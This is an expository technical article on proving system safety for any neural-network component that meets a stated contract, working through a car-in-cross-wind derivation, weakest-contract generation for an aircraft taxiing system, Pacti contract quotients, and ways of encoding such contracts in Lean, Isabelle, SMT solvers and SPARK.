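# Proving a system safe for every learned component that meets a stated contract

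## What it means to prove a property for every implementation

Formal verification uses proof to show that a program has some property in every case covered by a mathematical model of the program, whereas testing shows it only for the cases somebody tried. Such proofs become difficult when the program contains a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training, such as a neural network or a language model. For example, insurance software may hand difficult claims to a trained model, and a drone may take its steering commands from one. Engineers can reason line by line about the surrounding code they wrote, but the trained model is a long list of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them what it will output for a new input.

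We can still prove things about the whole program, as a small invented example shows. Suppose a pump calls a function twice a day and each time delivers the number of milligrams the function returns. The patient must never get more than 20 mg in a day. If the function always returns a number between 0 and 10, whatever its input, then two deliveries come to at most 20 mg and the requirement holds. The proof relies only on the bounds on the function's output, so it applies whether the function is a lookup table, a textbook formula or a network with a billion weights (the trained numbers that fix what a network computes). It also applies to a function that always returns zero and leaves the patient untreated, because the requirement only rules out overdose.

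The assumption about the function is a *contract*, a precise statement of what a component guarantees about its outputs when its inputs satisfy given conditions. The pump's contract puts no conditions on the inputs. Most contracts do, because a network that behaves well on ordinary sensor readings may produce any output for readings outside their range. A component is *opaque* when the proof refers to it only by name, type and contract, so that no step can use its internals. Its type is the kind of input it takes and output it returns, such as five real numbers in and one out. The *system theorem* is the proof that the whole system has its property whenever the component meets the contract. To *discharge* the contract means to prove that a particular component meets it.

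Two kinds of software do the checking. One is the proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq, Agda or Isabelle, in which people write proofs that a machine checks step by step. It accepts only what follows by its logical rules, except that a user may declare an *axiom*, a statement that the tool accepts without proof and that later proofs may use. A contract can enter a proof as an axiom or as a hypothesis in the theorem's statement.

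A neural-network verifier is automatic but much narrower, since it takes one network and tries to prove or refute a property of its inputs and outputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) defines the task with a precondition P on the inputs and a postcondition Q on the outputs. The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q, or concludes that none exists.

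### The three lemmas

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form of the method. (Vehicle is also the name of their software, which consists of a language for writing the contract once and a compiler that translates it for the other tools.) The paper starts from an ordinary program s with a gap in it, and uses s(h) to mean the program with the function h in the gap. Ideally, h would take objects with a human meaning, such as distances in metres, images or text, and return the right answer for each. Nobody can write that function down, so developers train a network f to approximate it.

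A network, however, only turns lists of real numbers into lists of real numbers, and it works best when the inputs are on a common scale. The program therefore needs an embedding e, which turns a meaningful object into numbers, and an unembedding u, which turns the network's output back into a meaningful result. The combination u ∘ f ∘ e, which applies e, then the network f, then u, fills the gap in the program.

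The proof involves three properties. Ψ is the property wanted of the whole system. Φ is the contract on whatever fills the gap, in meaningful units. Ξ is a property of the bare network, in its own rescaled numbers. Daggitt and colleagues then ask for three lemmas:

1. ∀h. Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h)). For every function h, if h meets the contract, the program that uses h has the system property.
2. ∀g. Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e). For every network g, if g has the network property, then g with its conversions meets the contract.
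3. Ξ(f). The actual network has the network property.

The lemmas combine by substitution. Substituting f for g in Lemma 2 shows that Ξ(f) implies Φ(u ∘ f ∘ e). Substituting u ∘ f ∘ e for h in Lemma 1 then gives Ψ(s(u ∘ f ∘ e)), which is the claim about the complete program.

In Lemma 1, the system theorem, h ranges over all functions of the right type. The statement doesn't assume that h is a network, so the proof can't refer to layers or weights and can use only the program s and the contract Φ. In Lemma 2, g ranges over all functions from one space of number lists to another, and the proof depends on what the two conversions do. In Lemma 3, f is one network with particular weights, and Ξ is either true or false of it. If somebody changes a single weight, Lemma 3 becomes a claim about a different network and needs a new proof, but the proofs of Lemmas 1 and 2 still hold.

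Lemma 1 has to hold for every function that satisfies the contract Φ, including functions that no training run would ever produce. If even one of these functions can make the system unsafe, the lemma is false, however well the real network behaves. The contract must therefore state every property of the component that safety depends on.

The contract can leave out anything the safety proof doesn't need, which is often most of what the component is for. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, prove in Rocq that a device dosing the antibiotic vancomycin never raises the drug's concentration in the patient's blood above a safe limit, assuming doses are far enough apart for each to peak before the next. The core of the contract is that the current concentration plus the peak the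 new dose will add must not exceed the limit. The contract does not require the dose to cure the infection. The network has five inputs and two hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes, but the Rocq proof, some 1,200 lines long, does not use that structure.

Daggitt and colleagues found in 2025 that existing tools gave the least help with Lemma 2, a problem they call the embedding gap. In their example of a car in a cross-wind, the embedding maps positions from −4 to 4 metres onto the range 0 to 1, so a bound of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. A road expert can judge the bound in metres but would struggle to interpret the converted value, and a real network may have tens of thousands of such inputs, which makes writing Ξ by hand impractical. Verifiers also cannot handle arbitrary conversion code or discrete inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input coded as 0.0 or 1.0. Restricting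 the verifier to those two values requires much more computation as such inputs multiply, so the usual practice is to allow the whole interval, and the network must then behave well even on meaningless inputs such as 0.97. Vehicle uses a compiler to generate Ξ from Φ, e and u. Its developers proved in Agda that this translation into verifier queries is sound, but as of 2025 they had not done the same for the translation into proof assistants.

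The 2026 paper reduces the scheme to two parts, showing that the network meets its specification and that every function meeting the specification makes the system safe. It also changes the notation, using Φ for the system property. The two parts are normally proved in different tools, and the proofs can be combined only if both tools use the same contract. Daggitt and colleagues know of only one earlier attempt to verify a neural-network controller together with its physical surroundings in this way, by Teuber and co-workers, who had a machine-checked proof of each part and connected the two with a pen-and-paper argument.

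### Why the network stays outside the proof assistant

An alternative is to define the network, including its weights, inside the proof assistant and prove everything there, but this has been done only for small networks. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the same tool, surveyed recent work in Coq (now Rocq) and found networks of 10 or 20 nodes. By 2025 the group put the largest network ever verified purely inside a proof assistant at "a few hundreds of neurons", or a few thousand weights, while specialised verifiers had reached networks with up to millions of neurons. The 2022 paper did prove a property in Agda of a car whose controller had over 20,000 nodes, but only because the verifier Marabou handled the network outside Agda. The variety of operators is a further difficulty. According to the 2026 paper, the machine-learning library PyTorch has some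 3,500, and the earlier attempts to represent trained networks in Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra supported three.

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, have since taken the opposite course and built a framework for defining, running and verifying networks within Lean. On 30 benchmark problems about networks that classify handwritten digits, checks in Lean confirmed 6 and an ordinary program outside Lean confirmed 13. Even those 6 relied on Lean's fast runtime arithmetic, and the kernel (the small core that checks every proof) cannot accept proofs about that arithmetic without extra assumptions. For a classifier with a single linear layer from 64 inputs to 10 outputs, George and colleagues also certified that slight changes to the pixels cannot alter its answer on 318 of 360 test inputs. One stage of refining a controller took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds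 in TorchLean under an exact, bit-level model of floating-point numbers. Speed was not the project's aim. These figures give no reason to expect that proof assistants will soon work with networks as large as those verifiers handle.

A faster proof assistant would not remove the second obstacle, which is that a network's internal structure is of no use in a proof. People prove things about a large conventional program by cutting it into parts, stating what each part does and combining the results. A sorting routine, for example, has a loop that maintains an order somebody can write down. A trained network has layers and neurons, but in general nobody can state what a given neuron is supposed to do, so there are no useful intermediate lemmas to prove. Daggitt and colleagues wrote in 2026 that a network has no "semantically meaningful decomposition". They concede that an opaque network rules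 out any reasoning about its structure in the proof assistant, but they know of no practical case that needs it. They conjecture that in any such case the network would itself split into smaller components, each with its own specification.

Keeping the network outside the proof assistant is also more practical. People who use Agda may have it recheck a file several times a minute, while verifying a large network can take hours or days. Networks keep training after release, so a copy inside the proof assistant would soon differ from the one in use.

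The case for bringing the network inside is that keeping it separate creates another gap. Developers train a model in one program, export it to a file in another format and verify the file. George and colleagues describe how operators, data layouts and number formats can change along the way, so that developers can prove a property of one object and deploy another. The objection is sound, but it applies to Lemma 3 and not to the system theorem, which doesn't mention the network.

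### Where the idea comes from

Contracts are much older than verified neural networks. Tony Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) attached a precondition and a postcondition to a piece of a program and gave rules for deriving such statements about large programs from statements about their parts. His later work on procedures extended this to calls. Once we have proved that a procedure's body meets its specification, we can use the specification wherever the program calls the procedure. The caller's proof remains valid if the body is rewritten, as long as the new body also meets the specification.

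Components that run side by side are harder to reason about, because each may behave well only as long as the others do, which can make the argument circular. Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy, in *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (1981), and Cliff Jones, with his rely and guarantee conditions of 1983, gave each component an assumption about its surroundings and a commitment to meet while that assumption holds. Misra and Chandy avoided circularity by induction: if the assumption has held up to a given point, the commitment holds one step further. This approach is called assume-guarantee reasoning. A controller in a feedback loop needs much the same argument, because its current outputs help determine its later inputs. The example of the car in a cross-wind comes from a 1990 verification exercise by Boyer, Green and Moore, in which the controller was ordinary code.

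For ordinary code, treating a procedure as opaque is a convenience, because anyone who doubts the specification can prove that the body meets it in the same tool and logic. This is not possible for a network of realistic size, so the proof that it meets its contract has to come from another program, in another format.

### A conditional theorem and a deployed model

When a proof assistant accepts Lemma 1, it has checked an if-then statement that mentions no particular model. It would accept the same proof even if the deployed network broke the contract on its first input, or if no function could meet the contract. A claim about a running system also requires Lemmas 2 and 3, and some reason to think that the network in Lemma 3 is the one that runs.

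In current practice, the proof assistant accepts Lemma 3 as a result reported by an external verifier, without checking it. Vehicle's output for Rocq contains the network as an opaque function and its contract as an axiom, justified by the verifier's separate run. In Isabelle, the contract becomes an explicit assumption. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that this requires trusting both Vehicle and the verifier.

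Even if the verifier is correct, the deployed network may not meet its contract. Most verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, while the deployed version computes with rounded ones, and Cordeiro and colleagues cite work by Jia and Rinard that finds floating-point counterexamples to properties certified over the reals. They also point out that parallel execution and automatic choices between algorithms can change a network's results from one run or machine to the next. Lemma 1 assumes that this doesn't happen, because its h is a mathematical function, which always returns the same output for the same input. Retraining can cause a failure too. A proof assistant may accept the proof that the pump never delivers more than 20 mg in a day, and the pump may still deliver 12 mg twice today because somebody retrained its network last week and nobody ran the verifier again.

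## Deriving the contract from the system proof

Proving the system theorem first requires finding a contract that makes it true. Daggitt and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this usually takes deep expertise in the problem domain but no new method, because people have spent decades breaking proofs about ordinary systems into parts. The usual way is to attempt the system proof with an unknown function in place of the network until a step fails for lack of information about that function, then make what the step needs the contract.

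Published accounts of the car in a cross-wind don't show how the contract is derived. Vehicle's tutorial *Exporting to Agda* introduces it with "After analysing the system, it turns out", and the proof is in the papers' supplementary files. The analysis is short enough to do by hand. We worked out the derivation below, and its variations, ourselves from the published model.

### The car in a cross-wind

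A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide. Its position is its distance from the centre line, positive on one side and negative on the other, so the car is on the road while its position is between −3 and 3. A wind blows across the road. Its speed can change by at most 1 per time step but has no upper limit. A sensor measures the car's position with an error of at most 0.25. At each step the controller, a function c, takes the current reading x and the previous reading y and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity. The controller gets no measurement of the wind or the velocity. The car starts on the centre line with the wind, the velocity and the stored sensor reading at zero. We want to prove that it never leaves the road.

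In each step of the model the wind changes first, the car then moves by its velocity plus the wind speed, the sensor takes a new reading, and the controller adjusts the velocity. Write p for the previous position, p′ for the current one and p″ for the next. Over the last step the car moved by p′ − p, which was its velocity plus the wind speed. In the next step the velocity will have changed by c(x, y) and the wind by some shift d, so the car will move by (p′ − p) + c(x, y) + d. Its next position is therefore

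p″ = 2p′ − p + c(x, y) + d.

The wind speed and the velocity, which may both be huge, have dropped out. The controller works from readings and not from true positions, so we bring in the sensor errors, e′ for the current reading and e for the previous one. Then p′ = x − e′ and p = y − e, and substituting gives

p″ = −2e′ + e + δ + d, where δ = c(x, y) + 2x − y.

Three of these four terms have nothing to do with the network. The two sensor errors contribute at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the wind shift at most 1. At this point the proof stops, because nothing limits δ. The road leaves room for 3 − 0.75 − 1 = 1.25, so we ask the network for that:

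if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

This is the contract in the Vehicle papers. Its first half is the *domain guard*, which limits the inputs that the guarantee covers. The guard also comes from the proof. A car on the road is at most 3 metres from the centre line, and the sensor adds at most 0.25 metres, so no reading can exceed 3.25 metres.

The rest of the proof is by induction. Suppose the car was on the road at two consecutive steps. Both readings then satisfy the guard, so the contract guarantees |δ| < 1.25, and the next position is less than 0.75 + 1 + 1.25 = 3 metres from the centre line. The car is therefore still on the road, and the same argument applies to the next step. To start the induction, we need two consecutive positions on the road. The car starts on the centre line with an exact reading, and the first step moves it only by the first wind shift,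 so its second position is at most 1 metre from the centre line. The starting state matters because a car that begins on the centre line with a sideways velocity of 5 leaves the road in one step, before any controller output takes effect.

The contract also describes sensible driving. δ is zero when the controller returns y − 2x, which equals −(x − y) − x. The difference x − y estimates how far the car has just moved, including the effect of wind. Subtracting it stops the drift, and subtracting x sends the car back to the centre line. Under the contract, the network's output may differ from this ideal by up to 1.25.

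For example, suppose the car has moved from 0.4 to 1.0 and the sensor has erred in the most harmful way, reading 0.15 and then 1.25. The ideal output for these readings is 0.15 − 2.5 = −2.35, and the contract requires an output greater than −3.6. With a wind shift of −1, an output of −3.6 would move the car by 0.6 − 3.6 − 1 = −4, to −3, exactly on the edge of the road. A looser bound on δ would therefore let the car leave the road.

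An induction in a proof assistant usually runs over single states, so the hypothesis has to describe one state instead of two consecutive positions. It is enough to assume that the car is on the road, that the stored reading is within 0.25 of the true position, and that the sum of position, velocity and wind speed has absolute value less than 2. This sum is the car's next position if the wind doesn't change, so a wind shift of 1 cannot take the car past 3. The first condition alone is too weak, because a car at 2.9 with a large outward velocity is on the road but about to leave it.

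The same condition underlies the hand-written controller in the original exercise by Boyer, Green and Moore. A notebook by Imandra, the company that makes the prover of the same name, reproduces their problem with whole numbers and an exact sensor. It lists 13 "good" combinations of the car's position with the sum of wind and velocity, and proves that a step from a good state always leads to another. In all 13, position, wind and velocity add up to between −2 and 2. The notebook also tests a faulty controller, for which the prover finds a counterexample with three successive wind shifts of +1. Such counterexamples help in deriving a contract because they show specific behaviour that the missing guarantee must exclude.

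### Changing the numbers

From the derivation, we can also work out how the contract must change when the rest of the system does. The tolerance on δ is half the road's width, minus the largest wind shift, minus three times the largest sensor error. For this road and wind, it is 2 − 3 × the largest sensor error.

| Largest sensor error | Tolerance on δ | Readings the guard must cover |
|---|---|---|
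| 0.1 | 1.7 | up to 3.1 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | up to 3.25 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | up to 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | up to 3.5 |
| 0.667 | 0 | up to 3.667 |

If a garage fits a slightly worse sensor, with an error of up to 0.3, the old proof no longer covers the car, even though the network hasn't changed. Someone must show that the network stays within 1.1 over a wider range of readings. At an error of two thirds, the tolerance is zero, and no function can satisfy the strict inequality, which would require an absolute value below zero.

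The contract is sufficient for safety but slightly stricter than necessary. For example, a reading of 3.25 can occur only if the car is at 3 and the sensor reads 0.25 too far out, so we know the current error, and δ could safely go as high as 2.25. Adding such exceptions near the edges would make the contract easier to meet but much harder to read.

### Computing the weakest contract

One contract is weaker than another if it accepts every component the other accepts and some more. The weakest contract that keeps a system safe accepts every component with which the system is safe and rejects all others. Software can compute this contract when the rest of the system has finitely many states. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway.

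A camera photographs the taxiway, and a 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses the picture to estimate how far the plane is from the centre line and how far its heading is off. A conventional controller steers by these two estimates. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it. Păsăreanu and colleagues modelled the controller and the plane's motion as a finite set of states with labelled transitions between them. The coarsest version has three bands for position (left, centre and right) and three for heading (left, straight and right), giving nine possible estimates. The controller has three commands: turn left, go straight and turn right.

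They left the camera and the network out of the model and allowed the estimates to take any value, however wrong. As a preliminary check they put in perfect perception and found no violation, so any remaining danger had to come from wrong estimates. The algorithm then takes five steps:

1. Combine the model with the safety property so that every violation leads to a special error state, and hide all events except those that pass between the model and the perception component.
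2. Work backwards from the error state. If a hidden event or a movement of the plane leads from some state to the error state, mark that state as an error too, because no estimate can prevent the violation from there.
3. Merge the runs that look identical from the perception side. If any of the merged runs is in the error state, treat all of them as errors, since that sequence of events doesn't guarantee safety.
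4. Allow, without restriction, every sequence of events that the model never produces.
5. Delete the error state and the transitions into it. The sequences that remain are the contract.

Păsăreanu and colleagues outline a proof that the result is the weakest contract if the contract may refer to both the estimates and the plane's true state. The backward step is related to an older idea from Hoare's tradition, the weakest precondition, which is the least that must be true before a piece of a program runs to guarantee a given outcome afterwards. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson et al., 2025) describes its backward analysis, which bounds the probability of an error over a sequence of scenarios, as a special case of this idea.

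The coarse taxiway model had 99 states. Computing a contract about the estimates alone took under a tenth of a second, and the contract had 7 states. With 101 position bands, which gave 303 possible estimates, the model had 92,709 states, the contract had 301, and the computation took about 82 seconds on a MacBook Air. The contract's size grew roughly in proportion to the number of possible estimates. The size of the network had no effect, because the model did not include the network.

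Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted rules about single images from the contract that also refers to the plane's true state. One rule covers a plane that is in the right-hand band and heading right, which only a left turn can save. The controller turns left for exactly three of the nine estimates: in the centre and heading right, on the right and heading straight, or on the right and heading right. The network may return any of these, even though two are wrong. When the plane is in the centre and heading straight, all nine estimates are acceptable because the plane can still recover from one bad command. These rules are stricter than the weakest contract, but anyone with a labelled image can test one, whereas the contract applies to whole sequences of estimates. The project's industrial partner used the rules to help work out requirements for the network.

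The contract about estimates alone suits an onboard monitor, because the plane has no direct access to its true position while it is moving. For example, if the plane starts centred and straight, the contract accepts a network that always returns estimates that make the controller go straight, regardless of the camera image. This works because the commands fully determine the plane's path in the model, so its position can be worked out from the sequence of estimates. If the model included wind or wheel slip, the same estimates could lead to several positions, and the third step would forbid the sequence if even one of them was an error. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that such a contract can be empty, when no condition on the estimates alone keeps the system safe.

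In the cross-wind example, a contract for the car's controller has to relate outputs to inputs, because no fixed sequence of outputs keeps the car on the road in every wind. Take any fixed sequence and compare three wind shifts of +1 with three of −1. By our arithmetic, the car's position after the third step differs by 12 metres between the two cases. The road is only 6 metres wide, so the car has left it in at least one of them.

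Păsăreanu and colleagues also estimated how often the real network would break the output-only contract. They ran it on 11,108 images, recorded how often each true state led to each estimate, and put these frequencies into the model. For both versions they tried, the probability of at least one violation tended towards 1 as runs grew longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version. We calculate from their published frequencies that a plane in the right-hand band heading right gets an unsafe estimate about 26% of the time, if errors in position and heading are independent, as their model assumes.

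A network that breaks an unnecessarily strong contract may still be safe, and the developers may be able to solve the problem by weakening the contract. Once the contract is the weakest possible, they have to improve the network, redesign the controller to tolerate more errors, or stop the plane when the estimates break the contract.

### Dividing the system's contract by the known parts

Computing a weakest contract in this way requires a model of everything except the network. A designer often has only contracts for the other parts, perhaps from their suppliers. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for that situation. Given a contract C for the whole system and a contract C′ for the part already chosen, the *quotient* C/C′ is the most permissive contract for the missing part under which the two parts together meet C.

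A small example in the paper has two components in a row. Given a number i ≤ 1, the system must return a number o′ ≤ 2i + 1. The first component takes i and returns a number o, with o ≤ 2i whenever i ≤ 2. The second component is missing, and its only input is o. Since i is at most 1, o is at most 2, which becomes the missing component's assumption. Since o is at most 2i, the missing component stays within the system's limit if it returns at most o + 1. Pacti computes the same contract, which assumes o ≤ 2 and guarantees o′ ≤ o + 1.

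Incer and colleagues give a formula for the exact quotient, but it produces long expressions that may contain variables other than the missing component's inputs and outputs. Pacti therefore returns a somewhat stricter contract that uses only those inputs and outputs. This is safe because any component that meets the stricter contract also meets the exact one. In the 2023 version of Pacti, every condition had to be a linear inequality.

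They also applied the quotient to a car that must stop at a crosswalk if a pedestrian is there. The system contract requires the car to behave correctly with probability at least 0.99 × (1 − 0.1d) when a pedestrian is present, where d is the distance to the crosswalk, between 1 and 10. The controller's contract guarantees a probability of at least 1.58p − 0.622, where p is the fraction of pedestrians the detector recognises, provided that p is at least 0.6. The quotient of the two contracts requires p to be at least 1.02 − 0.063d, and never below 0.6. This is about 96% at distance 1 and 71% at distance 5, and beyond a distance of about 6.7 only the 60% minimum applies. For objects that are not pedestrians, a detection rate of 30% is enough at every distance.

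These figures illustrate the method and are not a safety standard, since the system contract's minimum probability falls to zero at distance 10. The calculation also uses a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. But a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame because of dark clothing will probably miss the same person in the next, and a detection rate measured over a whole test set doesn't measure that.

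### Where to cut the system and how much to ask

One option is to analyse the whole system, with the network and its surroundings together. In the lecture slides *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, Daggitt (2026) calls this the dominant automated approach. Such tools follow the system for a fixed number of steps and slow down quickly as that number grows, so they could not prove that the car stays on the road forever. Induction over the whole system avoids the fixed limit but has trouble with larger networks. In the experiments of *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of NNCSs*, that method exceeded its one-hour limit on every network larger than 2 × 56 neurons.

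Where we cut the system determines which of the two proofs is harder. In the car example we cut between the sensor and the network. We could instead treat them as a single component that takes true positions and returns a velocity change. The equation p″ = 2p′ − p + c + d then immediately gives the contract that the velocity change must be within 2 of p − 2p′. The system proof no longer involves sensor errors, and the tolerance rises from 1.25 to 2. But a neural-network verifier cannot check this contract, because it analyzes only the network. We have to account for the 0.75 difference in one of the proofs, and cutting between the sensor and the network lets us do so in the system proof with one line of arithmetic.

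Păsăreanu and colleagues had no such choice. Only pixels pass between the camera and TaxiNet, and nobody has a formula for what a taxiway looks like in every light, so they kept the camera and the network together and cut where the estimates come out. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) describes this cut as typical of vision-based systems, with an observer that estimates the state on one side and a controller on the other. The cut keeps the system proof manageable, but no current tool can prove that the component meets the resulting contract, because the contract depends on how the world produces images.

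Designers can also cut a task into stages. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Ivanov et al. divided a racetrack into five kinds of segment and computed the conditions that must hold at the start and end of each. Their controller can then safely complete any track built from those segments.

A stronger contract makes the system theorem easier to prove but is harder for the network to meet. If we required the car's controller to return exactly y − 2x, safety would follow with 1.25 metres to spare, but a trained network would almost certainly fail to match the formula exactly. If we allowed a departure of 1.5 from this formula, networks would meet the contract more easily, but the system theorem would be false. A sensible starting point is therefore the loosest simple contract that still lets us prove the system safe. Control theory sometimes offers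 a candidate called a control envelope, which gives a set of actions already proved safe in each state. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* reuses control envelopes for networks.

A looser contract also guarantees less. A second theorem in the Imandra notebook shows that, under the hand-written controller, the car returns to the centre line once the wind has been steady for four steps, and remains there while the wind stays steady. The network's contract does not imply this. With a steady wind and an exact sensor, the car's next position is δ, so a network that meets the contract could keep the car 1.2 metres off centre indefinitely. To guarantee that the car settles within 0.1 metres of the centre, we would have to reduce the tolerance to 0.1, which is more than twelve times as strict as safety requires.

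### When nobody can write the specification

All of this assumes that a suitable condition exists. The car's controller has two numerical inputs with a physical meaning, and Daggitt and colleagues admitted in 2022 that the problem was hardly a challenge for a neural network. In pedestrian recognition, however, no formula over pixels separates pictures with a pedestrian from pictures without one, and if someone had such a formula, the car could use it instead of the network. They gave the difficulty of finding a specification as one reason why most verification work had concentrated on robustness, the property that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. People can state robustness without specifying the correct output, but robustness alone isn't enough to keep a car on the road.

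A contract about outputs alone partly answers this objection. The taxiway contract never mentions pixels, and software derived it without any definition of what a centre line looks like. But the method succeeded there because the plane's position in the model could be inferred from the commands. A pedestrian's presence doesn't depend on what the car has done. After any sequence of "nobody there" estimates, somebody may be on the crosswalk, so the algorithm would forbid every sequence that lets the car drive through, leaving only detectors that always make the car stop.

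To permit anything more useful, the contract has to refer to what is actually in the scene as well as to the detector's output, such as "if a pedestrian is on the crosswalk, the detector reports one." The rules for single taxiway images have this form, and Pacti's minimum detection rates are a statistical version of it. The system proof can use such a contract without defining "pedestrian", because it only needs whether one is present. Showing that the detector meets the contract is harder, because a verifier that receives only the network cannot tell which images contain pedestrians. Developers therefore have to rely on human labels and tests, or fit a contract to recorded data and accept a statistical guarantee.

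Writing a contract down is useful even if it can't be proved, and most contracts seem to be unwritten. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of the assumptions behind guarantees for cyber-physical systems, found few explicit assumptions about perception behind safety claims. Many analyses appeared to take accurate sensing for granted. Assumptions specific to neural networks were rare throughout, even for kinds of guarantee where the implementation commonly includes networks. Attempting the system proof with an unknown function in place of the learned component exposes such gaps, because the proof assistant rejects any step that relies on an unstated assumption.

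## Writing the contract in a proof tool

So far, the contract for the car's controller is a line of mathematics. Proof tools offer several ways to enter it. These look almost alike, but they differ in how much damage a wrong contract can do and in whether the contract appears when someone uses the tool to list a proof's assumptions.

The examples below are in Lean and leave out the longer proofs. They use rational numbers, as the Agda model of the car does.

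```lean
def MeetsContract (c : ℚ → ℚ → ℚ) : Prop :=
  ∀ x y, |x| ≤ 3.25 → |y| ≤ 3.25 → |c x y + 2*x - y| < 1.25

def StaysOnRoad (c : ℚ → ℚ → ℚ) : Prop :=
  ∀ p e d : ℕ → ℚ,
    p 0 = 0 → e 0 = 0 → |p 1| ≤ 1 →
    (∀ n, |e n| ≤ 0.25) → (∀ n, |d n| ≤ 1) →
    (∀ n, p (n+2) = 2 * p (n+1) - p n
            + c (p (n+1) + e (n+1)) (p n + e n) + d n) →
    ∀ n, |p n| < 3
```

A function of type `ℚ → ℚ → ℚ` takes two rational numbers and returns one. `MeetsContract c` is the contract for such a function c, and `StaysOnRoad c` is the safety property. The safety property covers all sequences of positions p, sensor errors e and wind shifts d that obey the model, and its long equation gives the car's next position. These definitions name the two statements without establishing that either is true.

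### An axiom about one named function

The most direct way is to introduce the network as an unknown function and assert the contract.

```lean
axiom net : ℚ → ℚ → ℚ
axiom net_ok : MeetsContract net

theorem car_safe : StaysOnRoad net := ...
```

The first line declares a Lean function called `net` with a type and no other properties. The second line adds the contract. Agda's keyword for such declarations is `postulate`.

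The Agda code that Vehicle generates, as printed by Daggitt and colleagues in 2025, postulates only the network. The contract is a definition whose proof calls a macro, which checks through Vehicle whether the verifier has confirmed the property. The contract is still logically an assumption, but the macro can fail if the network file has changed, whereas Agda would still accept a bare axiom.

The Agda safety theorem is also narrower than Lemma 1 of the same paper, because it covers only a car with the postulated controller, while Lemma 1 is stated for every h.

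### A hypothesis of the theorem

To state Lemma 1 in full, we make the controller a variable and the contract a hypothesis.

```lean
theorem safe_of_contract (c : ℚ → ℚ → ℚ) (h : MeetsContract c) :
    StaysOnRoad c := ...
```

Here h is a proof that c meets the contract, and anyone who applies the theorem must supply one. The earlier theorem now follows in one line, as `safe_of_contract net net_ok`. The general theorem doesn't follow from the earlier one, because `net` is a fixed name and we can't substitute another function for it. The general version is therefore worth proving first, even in a project that will later assert the contract as an axiom.

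A long proof may pass the function and its contract through dozens of lemmas, so proof assistants provide ways to bundle them. In Lean this is a structure:

```lean
structure Controller where
  act : ℚ → ℚ → ℚ
  ok  : MeetsContract act
```

A value of type `Controller` is a function together with a proof that it meets the contract, and a theorem can begin "for every `Controller` k". Isabelle has locales, which are named contexts with fixed variables and assumptions:

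```isabelle
locale car =
  fixes c :: "real ⇒ real ⇒ real"
  assumes ok: "abs x ≤ 3.25 ⟹ abs y ≤ 3.25
               ⟹ abs (c x y + 2*x - y) < 1.25"
```

Theorems proved inside the locale can assume `ok`. To use them for a particular function outside it, we must first prove `ok` for that function. In Rocq, a module type can declare a function and its contract, and the system proof can go in a module that takes any module of that type as a parameter. The module type states the contract with the keyword `Axiom`, which is misleading because whoever supplies the module must prove the contract, and Rocq does not assume it globally.

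### A function known to an automatic tool only by its contract

General-purpose solvers, which search for proofs automatically, have *uninterpreted functions*. These have a name and a type but no definition. In the solvers' common input language, the car's contract is:

```smt2
(declare-fun c (Real Real) Real)
(assert (forall ((x Real) (y Real))
  (=> (and (<= (- 3.25) x 3.25) (<= (- 3.25) y 3.25))
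      (< (- 1.25) (- (+ (c x y) (* 2.0 x)) y) 1.25))))
```

To prove one step of the induction, we add the constraints that the car was on the road at two consecutive steps, that the errors and the wind shift are within their limits, and that the next position is *off* the road. If the solver returns "unsat", no values satisfy all the constraints together, so the step is safe. The solver would also return "unsat" if the contract were contradictory, regardless of the rest of the query.

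SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada for verified software, attaches the contract to the function's declaration.

```ada
function Controller (X, Y : Float) return Float with
  Pre  => abs X <= 3.25 and abs Y <= 3.25,
  Post => abs (Controller'Result + 2.0*X - Y) < 1.25;
```

AdaCore's *Contracts of Functions in SPARK 2014* (2014) explains that, for a call in ordinary code, the proof tool checks the precondition, treats the result as an unknown value, and assumes that the value satisfies the postcondition. The domain guard must therefore be proved at each call. In the Lean version, a call with a reading of 4 is legal, but the contract gives no information about the result. SPARK's `Float` uses the machine's rounded arithmetic, so the system proof would have to include a margin for rounding.

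### What Lean's opaque keyword does

A component that is opaque in the sense used so far has a name, a type and a contract, but Lean's `opaque` keyword provides only the name and the type. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Definitions* chapter, an opaque constant has a body, but the kernel never replaces the constant with it. The type must be inhabited, meaning it has at least one value. If the user gives no body, Lean looks for a suitable value itself. In the logic, this value only shows that the type isn't empty and "plays no further role".

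Lean accepts `opaque net : ℚ → ℚ → ℚ` because the type `ℚ → ℚ → ℚ` is inhabited, for example by the function that always returns 0. We can then prove that `net 3 0` equals itself, but we can't prove any bound on it, so the contract has to come from an axiom or a hypothesis.

Combining `opaque` with a contract axiom can lead to a contradiction, because compiled programs run the hidden body. If that body always returns 0, it breaks the car's contract at readings of 3 and 0, where |0 + 6 − 0| is 6. Lean permits proofs by native evaluation, which run compiled code and accept its result. Such a proof could establish that `net 3 0` is 0, which contradicts the contract axiom even though other functions meet the contract.

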